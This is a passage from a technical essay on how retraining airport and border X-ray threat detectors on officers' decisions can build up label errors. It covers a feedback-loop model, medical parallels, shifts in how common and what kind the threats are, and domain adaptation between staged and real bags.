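Officers followed alarms about as often as alarms were right. They followed real alarms more often than false ones, so they were not choosing at random, and their own false alarm rate was only slightly higher than without a detector. But with the typical detector they dismissed about half of the real alarms on bare explosives. Bombs were easier to recognise than bare explosives, and officers found 79 to 88 per cent of them, even with the detector that flagged only 21 per cent of explosive threats.

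Real alarms are much rarer at a checkpoint than in this experiment. According to CASRA, projected images and covert tests bring the share of images with simulated explosives to about 1 to 2 per cent. At that rate, only 4 to 8 per cent of the typical detector's alarms would be real. If officers still matched their compliance to the share of real alarms, they would dismiss nearly every alarm. This is an extrapolation, because no experiment has tested a share that low, but it suggests that the laboratory figures understate the problem.

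Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, made the threats harder to spot by building bombs, guns and knives into electronic devices. They tested 100 professional officers and analysed data from 98. One group saw the devices in separate trays without a detector, a second did so with a detector, and a third saw the devices inside packed bags with a detector. The detector flagged 12 of the 16 bombs (75 per cent) and had a false alarm rate of 9 per cent.

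| Officers with the detector | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged bombs found | 58% | 46% |
| Unflagged bombs found | 40% | 18% |
| False alarms followed | 13% | 8% |

When the bombs were in trays, officers with the detector did find more of them than officers without it, but they also sent nearly twice as many harmless images to search. In both groups with a detector, the officers still found fewer bombs than the detector had flagged. Searching every item that set off an alarm would have caught at least 75 per cent of the bombs, whereas officers who could dismiss alarms caught roughly half of those in trays and two-fifths of those in bags.

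The officers' dismissals would make poor training labels. Of 100 flagged bombs in packed bags, 54 would enter the database as false alarms.

### Threats that raise no alarm

Each officer in the 2022 experiment saw only four unflagged bombs. Officers missed 60 per cent of those in trays and 82 per cent of those in packed bags, which Huegli and colleagues attributed to over-reliance on the detector. Over-reliance may be the cause, but bombs inside packed electronics are hard to see anyway, and no group looked at packed bags without a detector. The experiment therefore can't show how many of the unflagged bombs officers would have found without the detector.

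Officers do much better with unflagged bombs that are easier to recognise. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 airport officers and analysed data from 99. The detector flagged 48 of 64 bombs, again 75 per cent, but officers found between 90 and 93 per cent of all the bombs. Even if they found every flagged bomb, they must also have found at least 60 per cent of the unflagged ones. Retraining on these officers' decisions would give the detector many examples of bombs it had missed.

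That experiment was mainly about *miscues*, alarms that mark a harmless object while the real threat is somewhere else in the image. Each group saw 32 false alarms. For one group, all of them were on harmless bags. For another, all were miscues on bags containing a gun or knife. A third group saw half of each. Officers in the groups with miscues detected knives about 8 percentage points less often. Guns were easier to see, and the results for them were less clear.

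A miscue can produce a wrong label even when the officer judges the mark correctly. For example, the officer may recognise that the marked block is cheese, not explosive, but miss the knife beside it and clear the bag. Recording the dismissal only for the mark, as recommended earlier, avoids this error as long as the rest of the image stays unlabelled.

The same thing happens in cargo screening. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2017) describes a study of 46 Dutch and 21 Swiss customs employees, some of whom trained for four months. Detectors for cigarettes, weapons and narcotics flagged 75 per cent of their targets and gave false alarms on 25 per cent of images. Employees who used them found more contraband without raising more false alarms of their own, and the gain was largest for guns. Employees who used a fourth detector, which marked anomalies in the container's structure, found more goods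 hidden in the structure but missed more of those hidden in the freight. If a customs agency retrained a freight detector on those decisions, the freight detector could therefore become less sensitive because employees had used the structural one.

An officer who mostly repeats the detector's answer also adds little new information. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) simulated subway screening with detectors that were right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. With a simple "danger" or "safe" message, people using these detectors had a d′, which measures how well they told danger from safety, about 70, 41 and 11 per cent higher, respectively, than the detector alone. When the message also showed how sure the detector was, people using the most accurate detector did worse than the detector alone, with a d′ of 1.87 against 2.56. Only 18 graduate students provided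 usable data, six for each level of accuracy, so these figures are much weaker evidence than the experiments with officers.

### A toy model of the loop

A small calculation illustrates how these errors could build up over several rounds of retraining, but it is not a forecast for any real detector.

Let s be the detector's sensitivity, a the share of flagged threats that officers find, and b the share of unflagged threats that they find. Together, the officers and the detector find

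share found = as + b(1 − s)

Assume that the next version's sensitivity is k times this share, where k allows for some loss in training. The next sensitivity is then

next s = k[b + (a − b)s]

The sensitivity settles when it no longer changes from one version to the next. Setting the next s equal to s and solving gives

s = kb / (1 − k(a − b))

The table starts with a sensitivity of 0.90 and sets both a and k to 0.95.

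| Share of unflagged threats found (b) | After 1 round | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | Settles at |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0 |

If officers never find a threat without an alarm, each version of the detector can learn only from threats that the previous version flagged, so performance drops a little every round and never recovers. If officers find half of the unflagged threats, the detector loses only a few points and then stops declining.

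First-round sensitivity is similar in all three rows, between 0.81 and 0.86. An agency that tested only the first retrained version might accept a small loss without knowing whether sensitivity would settle at 0.83 or keep falling.

Real alarms that officers dismiss matter as much as alarms the detector fails to raise. With the officers' results from the 2022 experiment and k at 0.95, the detector would settle at 0.46 for devices in trays and 0.23 for devices in bags. If officers searched every bag with an alarm and never missed anything, a would rise to 1, and the detector would settle at 0.88 for trays and 0.77 for bags. The officers would be no better at finding unflagged devices, so the whole improvement would come from officers no longer dismissing real alarms.

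### What the result depends on

Small changes in a and k have a large effect because the losses repeat every round. With b at 0.2, raising both a and k from 0.95 to 0.99 lifts the final sensitivity from 0.66 to 0.91. If both were exactly 1, the detector would eventually reach perfect sensitivity for any b above zero, because it would keep everything it had learned and add something each round. If b were zero instead, its sensitivity would not change.

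The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that sensitivity is proportional to the share of threats found. If officers find 80 of 100 very similar pistols, the detector may well learn to recognise all 100, since a lower threshold can make up for evenly spread label errors. The assumption is more accurate when the missed threats look different from the rest, as ceramic knives do among pistols. In that case it makes sense to run the calculation separately for each type of threat, because an overall sensitivity of 0.83 could hide a type for which sensitivity has fallen to zero.

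The model also assumes that each version trains only on labels from the latest round. Most engineers would keep their older images, which slows the decline. Keeping them also prevents a complete collapse if verified threats remain a fixed share of the data. On the other hand, the model assumes that officers have the same chance of finding every unflagged threat. The threats that a detector misses may also be harder for people to see, so b could fall as the detector improves and only the hardest threats go unflagged.

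Finally, a and b are constant in the model, although officers' behaviour changes with experience. If a detector starts missing obvious guns, officers may trust it less and search more carefully, which would raise b and slow the decline. Officers have little reason to change how they search if the detector gets worse only on rare threats.

### Feedback loops in medicine

Hospitals face a similar problem when they retrain models that already influence treatment. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that wrongly predicts that an intensive-care patient will die. Doctors switch the patient to palliative care, the patient dies, and the record makes the prediction look correct. *Error amplification* occurs when such errors enter the training data and each update reinforces them.

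They simulated this with about 31,000 intensive-care records, using a model that predicted death within 48 hours. They trained it on data from 1996 to 1998 and updated it every year until 2019. The main simulations recorded every false positive as a death, as if the model made all the decisions. The model deteriorated more with a false alarm rate of 19 per cent, chosen to maximise a standard accuracy score at the start, than with a rate of 9 per cent. More complex networks also deteriorated more when false alarms were common, because they could fit the wrong labels more closely.

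The corrupted records hid the decline, since the model could look stable or even improve when judged by labels it had influenced. A silent trial, in which the model runs on live cases but nobody sees its predictions, would not reveal the problem either, because the predictions can't influence anyone. Adam and colleagues also tried several methods for learning from noisy labels, but none could handle such systematic errors.

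Human correction helped more than the researchers expected. They compared two models. One had a false alarm rate of 20 per cent, and people corrected a random half of its errors. The other had a rate of 10 per cent and no correction. Both began with about the same number of wrong labels, but the corrected model deteriorated less. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms removes only borderline errors, whereas random correction also removes some high-confidence errors. However, officers do not correct errors at random, and they are least likely to correct those involving the threats that are hardest to detect.

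In screening, missed threats create the wrong labels, so the equivalent remedy is to lower the alarm threshold so that the detector misses fewer threats. But this also produces more false alarms, and officers may respond by dismissing more correct alarms. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) argue that engineers should choose an alarm threshold by its effect on the user's final decision. Their example is a smoke alarm set to detect tiny amounts of smoke, which people learn to ignore. An agency would therefore have to test a new threshold with officers, because testing the detector alone would not show how many alarms they dismissed.

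Correct predictions can spoil training data too. If a hospital model predicts that a patient will decline and staff prevent it, the prediction looks like a false alarm in the records. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) explains that when a model already prompts such interventions, the model that replaces it produces miscalibrated risk scores.

The best measured example comes from CHARTwatch, a model in use on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 consecutive alerts, surveyed the clinicians, and used the results to choose realistic settings for simulated retraining. In the scenario closest to the real hospital, an alert had about a 10 per cent chance of preventing the bad outcome. Each retraining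 lowered AUC, which measures ranking, by less than 2 percentage points, but the losses added up over time.

Removing patients who had an alert but no recorded decline seemed to reduce the damage. Engineers retraining a checkpoint detector could similarly leave out alarms that officers dismissed without a search, instead of labelling those objects harmless. They would lose many correct examples of harmless laptops and food, which the detector needs to raise fewer false alarms. Alarms that led to a search that found no threat could replace some of these examples.

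### When feedback loops stay stable

A feedback loop can settle and still leave the detector performing badly. In the toy model, each round multiplies the distance from the final sensitivity by k(a − b). If this factor is below 1, sensitivity always settles, but the final value may be 0.83 or zero.

Research on *performative prediction*, meaning predictions that influence the outcomes they predict, makes the same distinction. Perdomo and colleagues showed in 2020 that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss function is well behaved. The resulting model is stable in the sense that retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model again, but another model might perform better. In screening, the detector can influence a bag's label but not its contents, so a stable model can be one that repeats its own past mistakes.

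Taori and Hashimoto found in 2022 that, when a model's outputs became part of its later training data, bias grew less if those outputs behaved like random samples from the training data. Suppose 70 per cent of similar images are labelled "harmless" and 30 per cent "threat". A model that gives each answer in those proportions passes on roughly the same mix, while one that always gives the most common answer passes on only "harmless". An alarm threshold above 0.3 can have the same effect as always giving the most common answer. None of these images triggers an alarm, so officers may find fewer of the threats, and the share labelled "threat" could drop further in the next round.

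Models can sometimes improve by learning from their own predictions. Doak, Smith and Ingram (2020), in *Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation*, retrained models on a selection of their own predictions and added steps to correct wrong labels. These models generally did better on new data than models that never changed. Avoiding a feedback loop by never updating a detector is therefore not necessarily safer, since the detector will also get worse if its images change enough.

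A screening agency can retrain a detector on officer feedback most safely when its officers find nearly as many threats without an alarm as with one, staff search every bag that triggers an alarm, and some training labels are independent of the detector.

### Recording the officer's view first

The system can hide the detector's marks until the officer has recorded a decision. This first decision provides a label that the marks did not influence, and the officer can still make a different final decision after seeing them. The extra time is small if few bags have alarms. If 5 per cent do and the officer spends six more seconds on each, the average time per bag rises by 0.3 seconds.

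Officers would first search the image without the help of the detector's marks, and might then be reluctant to change their first answer. They could also rush that answer because they know the detector will check the bag afterwards. The officer's general trust in the detector would still influence the label, even though a particular alarm would not.

An airport can avoid some of these problems by searching every bag that sets off an alarm, whatever the officer decided. This automated decision did best in 2018, with the marks hidden during the officer's first look. Huegli and colleagues also recommended searching every alarmed bag, for security reasons. According to CASRA, computer simulations suggest that airports could resolve alarms on 5 per cent of bags without extra staff, but that 20 per cent would be impractical. Officers would still have to look for threats that the detector had not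 flagged.

### Blind second readings

In a blind second reading, another officer judges the same image without seeing the detector's marks or the first officer's decision. At six seconds an image, rereading all the bags in the million-bag example would take almost 1,700 hours. Rereading a random 1 per cent would take 17 hours, but that sample would contain only two of the 200 threats on average.

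Rereading the dismissed alarms is a better use of time. If about 50,000 bags raise alarms and officers dismiss nearly all of them, rereading those would take around 80 hours. The second officer should see them mixed with bags that raised no alarm, because the reading would not be blind if the officer knew the detector had flagged every image. Mixing in an equal number would double the time.

The readings have to take place while the bag is still at the checkpoint, so that a search can settle any disagreement.

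### Lanes without the detector

In a comparison lane, the detector runs in the background and stores its marks, but officers see no alarms. The lane provides labels from officers working without its help and shows how the detector changes their decisions. A computer should assign bags or shifts to the comparison at random, since a lane used mainly by business travellers would receive different bags from one used by families.

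Planted threats would make the comparison much more informative. If an agency sent 300 through each type of lane, and officers found 80 per cent in lanes with alarms and 60 per cent in lanes without, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 percentage points. To measure over-reliance, the agency should plant threats that the detector is known to miss. Officers would see no mark in either lane, so a lower detection rate in the lane with the detector would suggest that they were treating unmarked bags as safe. The 2022 experiment lacked this comparison for packed bags.

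The main drawback is that officers may miss threats that the detector would have helped them find. In the 2020 experiment, overall detection was lower when the detector was on for only a quarter of bags than with either of the other two settings. Given the 2018 results, detection would probably suffer most among new officers and for bare explosives. An agency could reduce the risk by searching any bag that had a hidden alarm once the officer has cleared it. It should also change the lane without visible alarms unpredictably, so that nobody carrying a weapon can choose it.

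### A fixed share of verified data

Verified data limit the damage even if officers continue to rely on the detector. Here, verified means that someone established the label independently of both the detector and the officer's reading of the image, by planting the threat or through the random searches described earlier. If w is the share of threats in the training data with verified labels, the toy model becomes

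s = k[w + (1 − w)b] / (1 − k(1 − w)(a − b))

| Share of unflagged threats found (b) | No verified threats | 10% verified | 30% verified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

Verified threat images help most where officers find the fewest threats without an alarm from the detector. These images have to remain a fixed share of the training data, because a set added only at the start becomes a smaller share as officers' labels accumulate.

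Staging enough threats need not take long. In the million-bag example, with 200 real threats, 86 staged ones would make up 30 per cent of the total. At Liang and colleagues' pace, packing, scanning and labelling them would take about two and a half hours, excluding the time needed to obtain the items. But the calculation assumes that the verified threats include every type in the right proportions. Staged pistols would not help a detector that had stopped recognising ceramic knives, so the agency would have to keep adding the types that are hardest for its officers and detector to recognise.

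## When threats become rarer, more common or different

An agency that adds staged threats in the right proportions has to keep revising them, because the threats at a checkpoint change. Engineers use the term *distribution shift* for any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now meets. Threats can shift in three ways:

- **Prevalence** changes when threats become rarer or more common but look the same as before.
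- **The mix of threats** changes when some known types become more common than others, for example when knives overtake pistols.
- **A new kind of threat** is an item or a form of concealment that no training image shows.

The agency can use arithmetic to correct for a change in the prevalence or mix of threats, as long as it can measure the change, but it needs new images to account for a new kind of threat.

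### What an alarm means when threats are rare

A detector's sensitivity and false alarm rate do not depend on how common threats are, but the share of alarms that are real does. With prevalence π, sensitivity s and false alarm rate f,

share of alarms that are real = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

The table applies this to one detector with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent.

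| Prevalence | Real alarms per million bags | False alarms per million bags | Share of alarms that are real | Chance of a threat in a bag with no alarm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% | 1 in 940 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 49,995 | 0.18% | 1 in 95,000 |

An officer who opened every bag with an alarm would find a threat in about one in 7 of them at the highest prevalence and about one in 560 at the lowest. Officers' labels would probably get worse too, because officers tend to miss more threats and dismiss more alarms when threats are rare. A fall in prevalence can therefore add label noise even when the detector hasn't changed.

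Average precision also depends on prevalence, because precision is the share of the detector's marks that are correct. A detector can score 0.95 on a test set in which every bag contains a threat and still raise almost only false alarms at an airport, where threats are rare.

A change in the mix of threats changes a detector's average sensitivity, even though its sensitivity to each type stays the same. Suppose a detector finds 95 per cent of pistols and 50 per cent of ceramic knives. If four in five threats are pistols and the rest are ceramic knives, its overall sensitivity is 86 per cent. If pistols fall to two in five, it drops to 68 per cent. Real detectors also perform better on some types than others. The model that Liang and colleagues recommended for checkpoints had an average precision of 0.98 for blunt weapons but 0.79 for sharp ones, when each view was judged separately. An agency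 that records results by type can recalculate the average whenever the mix changes.

### Adjusting the scores

When only the prevalence changes, the agency can adjust the detector's scores without retraining. Bayes' rule gives the adjustment, which is simplest in odds. A probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so 0.95 is 19 to 1. If the detector's scores are accurate probabilities at prevalence π, then at a new prevalence π′

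new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] ÷ [π/(1 − π)]

Suppose engineers trained the detector on a set in which half the bags contained threats, but now use it where only one bag in 1,000 does. Correcting for this difference divides the odds of a threat by 999. A score of 0.95 then means a 1.9 per cent chance of a threat, and even a score of 0.999 means only a 50 per cent chance.

The correction doesn't change the order in which the detector ranks bags, so it is useful mainly for setting the threshold. An agency that wants to search every bag with at least a 1 per cent chance of containing a threat needs a threshold of 0.91 on the original scale. If prevalence falls to one in 10,000, the same policy needs a threshold of 0.99, and the detector will miss more of the remaining threats. An agency that cares more about catching bombs than about limiting searches might prefer to keep the threshold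 at 0.91.

The same idea applies when the mix of categories changes. Engineers multiply the probability of each category, including "harmless", by its new share divided by its old share, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Both corrections assume that each category looks the same as it did in training. They also need accurate probabilities to start with, but label noise shrinks a detector's scores.

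### Estimating prevalence from alarm counts

The correction needs the new prevalence, which no checkpoint observes directly. Alarm counts offer an indirect estimate. The share of bags that trigger an alarm, q, is the sum of the real and false alarms, sπ + f(1 − π). Solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the detector in the table raises 5,850 alarms on 100,000 vehicles, q is 0.0585 and the estimated prevalence is 0.0085/0.85, or 1 per cent. Chance alone would usually move the estimate no more than 0.2 percentage points from the true prevalence.

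The method is nearly useless for rare threats. 100,000 bags would produce about 5,000 alarms if none contained a threat and about 5,008 if ten did, but chance alone moves the count by up to 135 either way. Estimating a prevalence of one in 10,000 to within half its value would take about 100 million bags. A small error in f distorts the estimate even more. If the false alarm rate is actually 5.1 per cent and the agency assumes 5, it will estimate about 13 threats per 10,000 bags when there is only one.

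Officers' labels introduce a further error, because the formula needs values of s and f measured against ground truth. At the earlier checkpoint where officers searched only the bags with alarms, sensitivity calculated from the search records was 100 per cent instead of 80. With the recorded rates, the formula estimates 160 threats per million bags, which is just the number officers found.

Such an estimate could still track a trend if the share of threats that officers and the detector found stayed constant. But suppose the number of threats halves from 200 to 100, and officers, who now see fewer real alarms, find 60 per cent of the threats instead of 80 per cent. Recorded threats fall from 160 to 60, a drop of 62 per cent. If the agency used that figure to adjust the detector's scores, it would lower them too far.

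The agency can estimate the detection rate, s, from planted threats. To estimate the false-alarm rate, f, it needs a random sample of bags that staff search in full. It can't use the alarm rate on ordinary traffic for f, because that is q, and setting f equal to q always gives an estimated prevalence of zero.

### Scanning ordinary traffic at the US border

A scanner's position can change the prevalence of threats among scanned vehicles far more than smugglers' behaviour. CBP has used large vehicle scanners since 1996, mostly in secondary inspection, on vehicles an officer had already picked out. In 2020, according to GAO, it began installing drive-through portals ahead of the first booth to scan ordinary traffic. The share of vehicles scanned on the southwest border has risen since then.

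| | Fiscal year 2020 | Fiscal year 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Passenger vehicles | 2% | 8% | about 9% |
| Commercial vehicles | 16% | 27% | 32% |

As an invented example, suppose that one in 100 vehicles referred to secondary inspection carries contraband, compared with one in 10,000 in ordinary traffic at the portal. If a detector were moved from secondary inspection to the portal, the share of its alarms that were real would fall from 15 per cent to 0.18 per cent. A score that corresponded to a 50 per cent chance of contraband in secondary inspection would correspond to a chance of about 1 per cent at the portal.

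The real difference in drug prevalence between vehicles sent to secondary inspection for scanning and other vehicles is unknown. According to GAO, CBP's scanning plan attributed over 90 per cent of drug seizures in fiscal years 2017 to 2021 to scans of about 2 per cent of passenger vehicles in secondary inspection. That is more than 400 times as many seizures per vehicle as among the other 98 per cent. Some of this gap exists because officers are good at picking suspicious vehicles, and some because they rarely search the others. Treating the seizure ratio as the prevalence ratio would repeat the mistake of assuming that unsearched vehicles are harmless.

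Vehicles scanned by the portals are not a random sample of all traffic. *Border Security* (Benedict, 2026), GAO's testimony to Congress, explained that the portals scan every vehicle approaching the booth unless its driver chooses an opt-out lane. Local officials decide how to inspect drivers who opt out. If those drivers are more or less likely to carry contraband, its prevalence among scanned vehicles will differ from its prevalence in all traffic, so CBP would need to log opt-outs and what officers found in those vehicles.

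What officers find also depends on the type of portal. Between May 2024 and May 2025, CBP reported these seizures:

| Portal | Vehicles | Seizures | Drugs | Cash |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low-energy | Passenger | 48 | over 1,100 kg | $30,000 |
| Multi-energy | Commercial | 34 | over 9,400 kg | none listed |

The average drug seizure was about 23 kilograms from passenger vehicles and 276 kilograms from commercial ones. A detector trained mainly on drug loads from trucks would have had few examples of the small packages typical of cars.

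GAO does not report what share of contraband officers missed or what share of harmless vehicles they referred, but its traffic figures allow a rough estimate of the second for passenger vehicles. About 76 million entered across the southwest border in fiscal year 2024. If portals account for the whole rise in the share scanned, from 2 to 8 per cent, they scanned about 4.6 million. Officers referred almost 28,000 of these, or 0.6 per cent, and since hardly any referrals led to a seizure, that is also roughly their false alarm rate. There was about one seizure for every 95,000 scans, which is only a lower limit on prevalence because nobody knows how much contraband got through.

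Even the number of scans is uncertain. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that CBP had not accurately recorded how much it used its scanners, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Dinged on Port of Entry Inspections in OIG Report*.

The location of the portals also creates a problem for training. San Ysidro and Otay Mesa in California and the DeConcini crossing at Nogales, Arizona, are among the busiest crossings, but they lack space for portals, and CBP had left these crossings out of its plans. In fiscal year 2020, secondary scans of passenger vehicles at San Ysidro, Otay Mesa and Nogales accounted for nearly 40 per cent of all seizures at land ports. If CBP combined its older seizure images with new portal images, much of the confirmed contraband would come from one set of scanners and most of the harmless vehicles from another. A detector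 could then score well in training by recognising the scanner instead of the contraband.

### Staged bags and everyday bags

Researchers at Duke University ran into this problem with airport baggage. Staged bags differ from the much more plentiful stream of commerce in more than their threats, so combining the two sets may not give the best of both.

Staged bags are less varied than real ones. The images that Liang and colleagues collected showed only 182 different threat items. Ten blunt weapons appeared in 3,366 images, an average of more than 300 each. To save time, staff used the same bag for several threats, changed a few of the harmless contents between scans, and turned the bag over to scan it again. The test images came from the same collection, so the high scores for blunt weapons may partly reflect the detector's training on images of the same weapons.

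In *Background Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Semi-Supervised Convolutional Object Detection of Threats*, Sigman, Spell and colleagues (2020) continued the project by adding stream-of-commerce images. They hoped that a wider range of harmless objects would reduce false alarms. Every staged image in their data contained a threat, and they assumed that the stream-of-commerce images contained none.

They first tried the simplest approach, adding the ordinary images as examples with nothing to find. The detector then raised no false alarms on ordinary test images but still made the usual errors on staged ones. The researchers concluded that it had learned to tell the two sources apart and to leave anything from a real checkpoint unmarked. Possible clues included noise at the edges of the image, traces of the laboratory scanners, and the way bags bunch together on a real conveyor belt. Such a detector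 could miss a gun at an airport because every airport image in its training data was labelled harmless.

Their remedy uses *adversarial training*. Alongside the detector, they trained two small networks, called discriminators, to predict whether an image came from a staged bag or an ordinary one. One used the regions that the detector proposed as possible objects, and the other used the whole image. The detector's training rewarded it for finding threats and penalised it for producing internal features that helped the discriminators identify the source. This pushed the detector to ignore the traces of each source.

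Matching all the features would have been a mistake, since threats were present in one set and supposedly absent from the other. Sigman and colleagues therefore matched only the backgrounds. If c is the category of an object, the features in ordinary images should follow

p(features, ordinary) = Σ p(features given c, staged) × p(c, ordinary)

where the sum runs over every threat category and the background. If ordinary bags contain no threats, p(c, ordinary) is 1 for background and 0 for everything else, so only the background term remains. The method leaves out any staged region that overlaps a labelled threat, and compares the rest with the ordinary images.

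They tested the method on staged images from two scanner makers. The table gives the average precision for each type of threat.

| Threat | Maker A, standard | Maker A, adapted | Maker B, standard | Maker B, adapted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Knives | 0.832 | 0.839 | 0.894 | 0.914 |
| Guns | 0.931 | 0.955 | 0.985 | 0.986 |
| Blunt weapons | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| Liquids, aerosols and gels | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.936 | 0.951 |

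Most of the gains are small, and they were measured on staged bags. The method was meant to reduce false alarms on everyday bags, but the researchers withheld those results for security reasons, so there is no public evidence of how well it worked on them.

The assumption that ordinary bags are harmless is reasonable for guns. Sigman and colleagues noted that American officers caught 4,432 firearms in 2019 while screening about a billion passengers, or one for every 225,000. The researchers' larger set had just over 70,000 ordinary images, so it probably contained no guns, even if officers had missed as many as they found.

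The assumption that ordinary bags contain nothing the detector should find is weaker for liquids, one of its four target categories, because passengers often pack bottles that are too large. Training would treat an oversized bottle in an ordinary bag as background, and the adversarial part of training would also push the bottle's features towards those of harmless objects. At a border, the assumption would fail for any prohibited item that passengers commonly carry. If 9 per cent of bags contained prohibited farm items, as APHIS found for air passengers, 70,000 ordinary images would include about 6,300 wrong labels.

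Liang, a member of the same group, argued in the Duke doctoral thesis *Deep Automatic Threat Recognition* (2020) that missing labels would become more likely as agencies collected data from real airport traffic, and that positive-unlabelled learning fitted such data better.

### Later approaches

Later methods try not to treat every ordinary bag as background. Li, Horton and colleagues (2023), in *Zero shot domain adaptation for x-ray baggage scanning*, kept adversarial training but took each object's class into account when matching features. They reported better results than with conventional adaptation.

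*ALDI-ray* (2025), which adapts a general self-training method to security X-rays, reports that many recent methods add *self-training*, in which a detector marks unlabelled images and then learns from its own marks. In principle, a detector could learn this way from a real threat in an ordinary bag, but self-training is risky when threats are rare. With one threat per 10,000 bags, more than 99.8 per cent of the alarms that the detector in the first table raised on ordinary bags would be false. Using only the most confident marks would help, but engineers would need bag searches to check that enough of those marks were correct.

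Synthetic images are another option, though the evidence from vehicle scans is discouraging. In *Synthetic threat injection using digital twin informed augmentation*, Krofcheck, John and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories used 387 scans of tractor-trailers from a multi-energy portal. They doubled the training examples of two staged targets by projecting extra copies into the images. Averaged over six detectors, mAP fell by 0.03 for one target and 0.07 for the other. Neither fall was statistically significant, and with so few images the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, it gives no reason to expect pasted threats can replace real ones.

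Developers still rely on artificial data because they have little else. *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection* contains 17,360 images of staged explosive devices, made because no representative public dataset existed. In 2026 the Department of Homeland Security released 250 synthetic CT images of carry-on bags. An official quoted in HSToday's *DHS Science and Technology Directorate Launches Synthetic Baggage Image Tool* said that only a limited number of images of prepared bags were available, and that developers had to be vetted before seeing them.

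### Seasons and routes

Ordinary bags also change with the season and the route. Winter coats and boots add clutter, summer travellers carry more sunscreen, and a flight full of families brings different bags from one full of business travellers. Liang's thesis notes that real-world data can drift over time or follow the seasons, but there seem to be no published measurements of how much seasons or routes affect a baggage detector.

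Suppose a detector's false alarm rate is 3 per cent on business travellers' bags and 8 per cent on families' bags. In March, 70 per cent of the bags belong to business travellers, and the overall rate is 4.5 per cent. In August the proportions are reversed, and the rate rises to 6.5 per cent. If the agency still used March's false alarm rate in the alarm-count formula, it would conclude that 2.3 per cent of August's bags contained threats, even if none did.

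Retraining on only the latest month could make a detector worse, because one trained just on August's bags would be poorly prepared for winter coats. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping images from a full year and every major route in the training set, and by comparing August with the previous August. Labels from busy holiday periods are also likely to be less reliable.

Using separate models for different types of vehicle is another way to cope with varied traffic. *Smarter Screening*, a World Trade Organization case study, describes a Lithuanian customs system that sorts railway wagons and road vehicles into nine categories, then selects the most suitable algorithm. If more wagons and fewer trucks arrive, the system uses its wagon algorithms more often, but still applies each algorithm to the type of vehicle it was built for. Customs staff also enter the results of physical inspections,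 which can support further training. These results are selective labels, because they exist only for inspected vehicles and the system's risk rankings help analysts choose which vehicles to inspect.

### Items that nobody has labelled

Smugglers change their methods in response to screening, so a new concealment method can be in use well before any agency has a labelled image of it. The corrections for prevalence and mix don't help in this case. To adjust a category's score, engineers divide its new share by its old one, but a new category's old share is zero. The alarm-count formula also fails, because nobody knows the detector's sensitivity to the new item.

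Most detectors can name only the categories in their training data, a limitation that *STING-BEE* (2025) calls a "closed-set paradigm". *XSeg* (2026) reports that existing methods do worse on new arrangements of threats. A detector may still flag a new knife because it resembles an old one, but an item unlike anything in the training set will probably get a low score. Officers are also more likely to miss unfamiliar items, so the first examples usually enter the database labelled "harmless".

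The first correct label for a new type of weapon may come from a random search, a search for an oversized bottle, or a warning from another country. The officer who finds the item needs a way to record it as "unknown". If the form offers only a fixed list of categories, the officer may enter the weapon as a "tool", and the next version of the detector will learn that mistake.

Once an agency has the item, it can stage more examples. At Liang and colleagues' pace, 300 images would take about nine hours. But 300 images of one knife mainly teach the detector to find that knife, so the agency should use knives of different sizes and materials, hidden in different ways and in different bags.

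Earlier images of the item can undermine this work. Suppose officers had already cleared 40 bags that contained the new knife, and the agency adds 20 staged images. Only a third of the 60 images then have the label "threat", and if they look alike, the detector learns to give the knife a probability of about 0.33. Engineers should therefore train a provisional detector on the staged images, run it on the stored images of cleared bags, and ask experts to review the highest scores before the final retraining. This works only if the agency has kept the images, and as Liang points out, storing them can create a security or privacy risk.

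Models that combine images with language may eventually reduce the need for labelled examples. An *open-vocabulary* detector compares parts of an image with a written description, so an officer could in principle type the name of a new item and search for it immediately. *OneFocus* (2026) cites work from 2025 that applies this idea to X-ray screening. *STING-BEE* trained a related model on 46,642 scans with written captions, covering 21 categories of threat, and reported that it outperformed earlier models on images from other settings. But a model can do well on unfamiliar images of pistols and still fail to recognise a type of weapon that was missing from both its training images and their captions. To check for this, an agency would have to leave one type of threat out of training entirely and then test the model on it.

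## When the scanner changes

A new scanner produces a different image of the same bag, so a detector can get worse even when the threats and bags haven't changed. *Exploring Endogenous Shift for Cross-Domain Detection* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2022) traces these differences to the type of machine, its hardware settings and its wear, and notes that people usually don't notice them. After an agency replaces its scanners, its archived labels are still correct, but the archived images no longer look like the ones the detector receives.

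### The same knife on different machines

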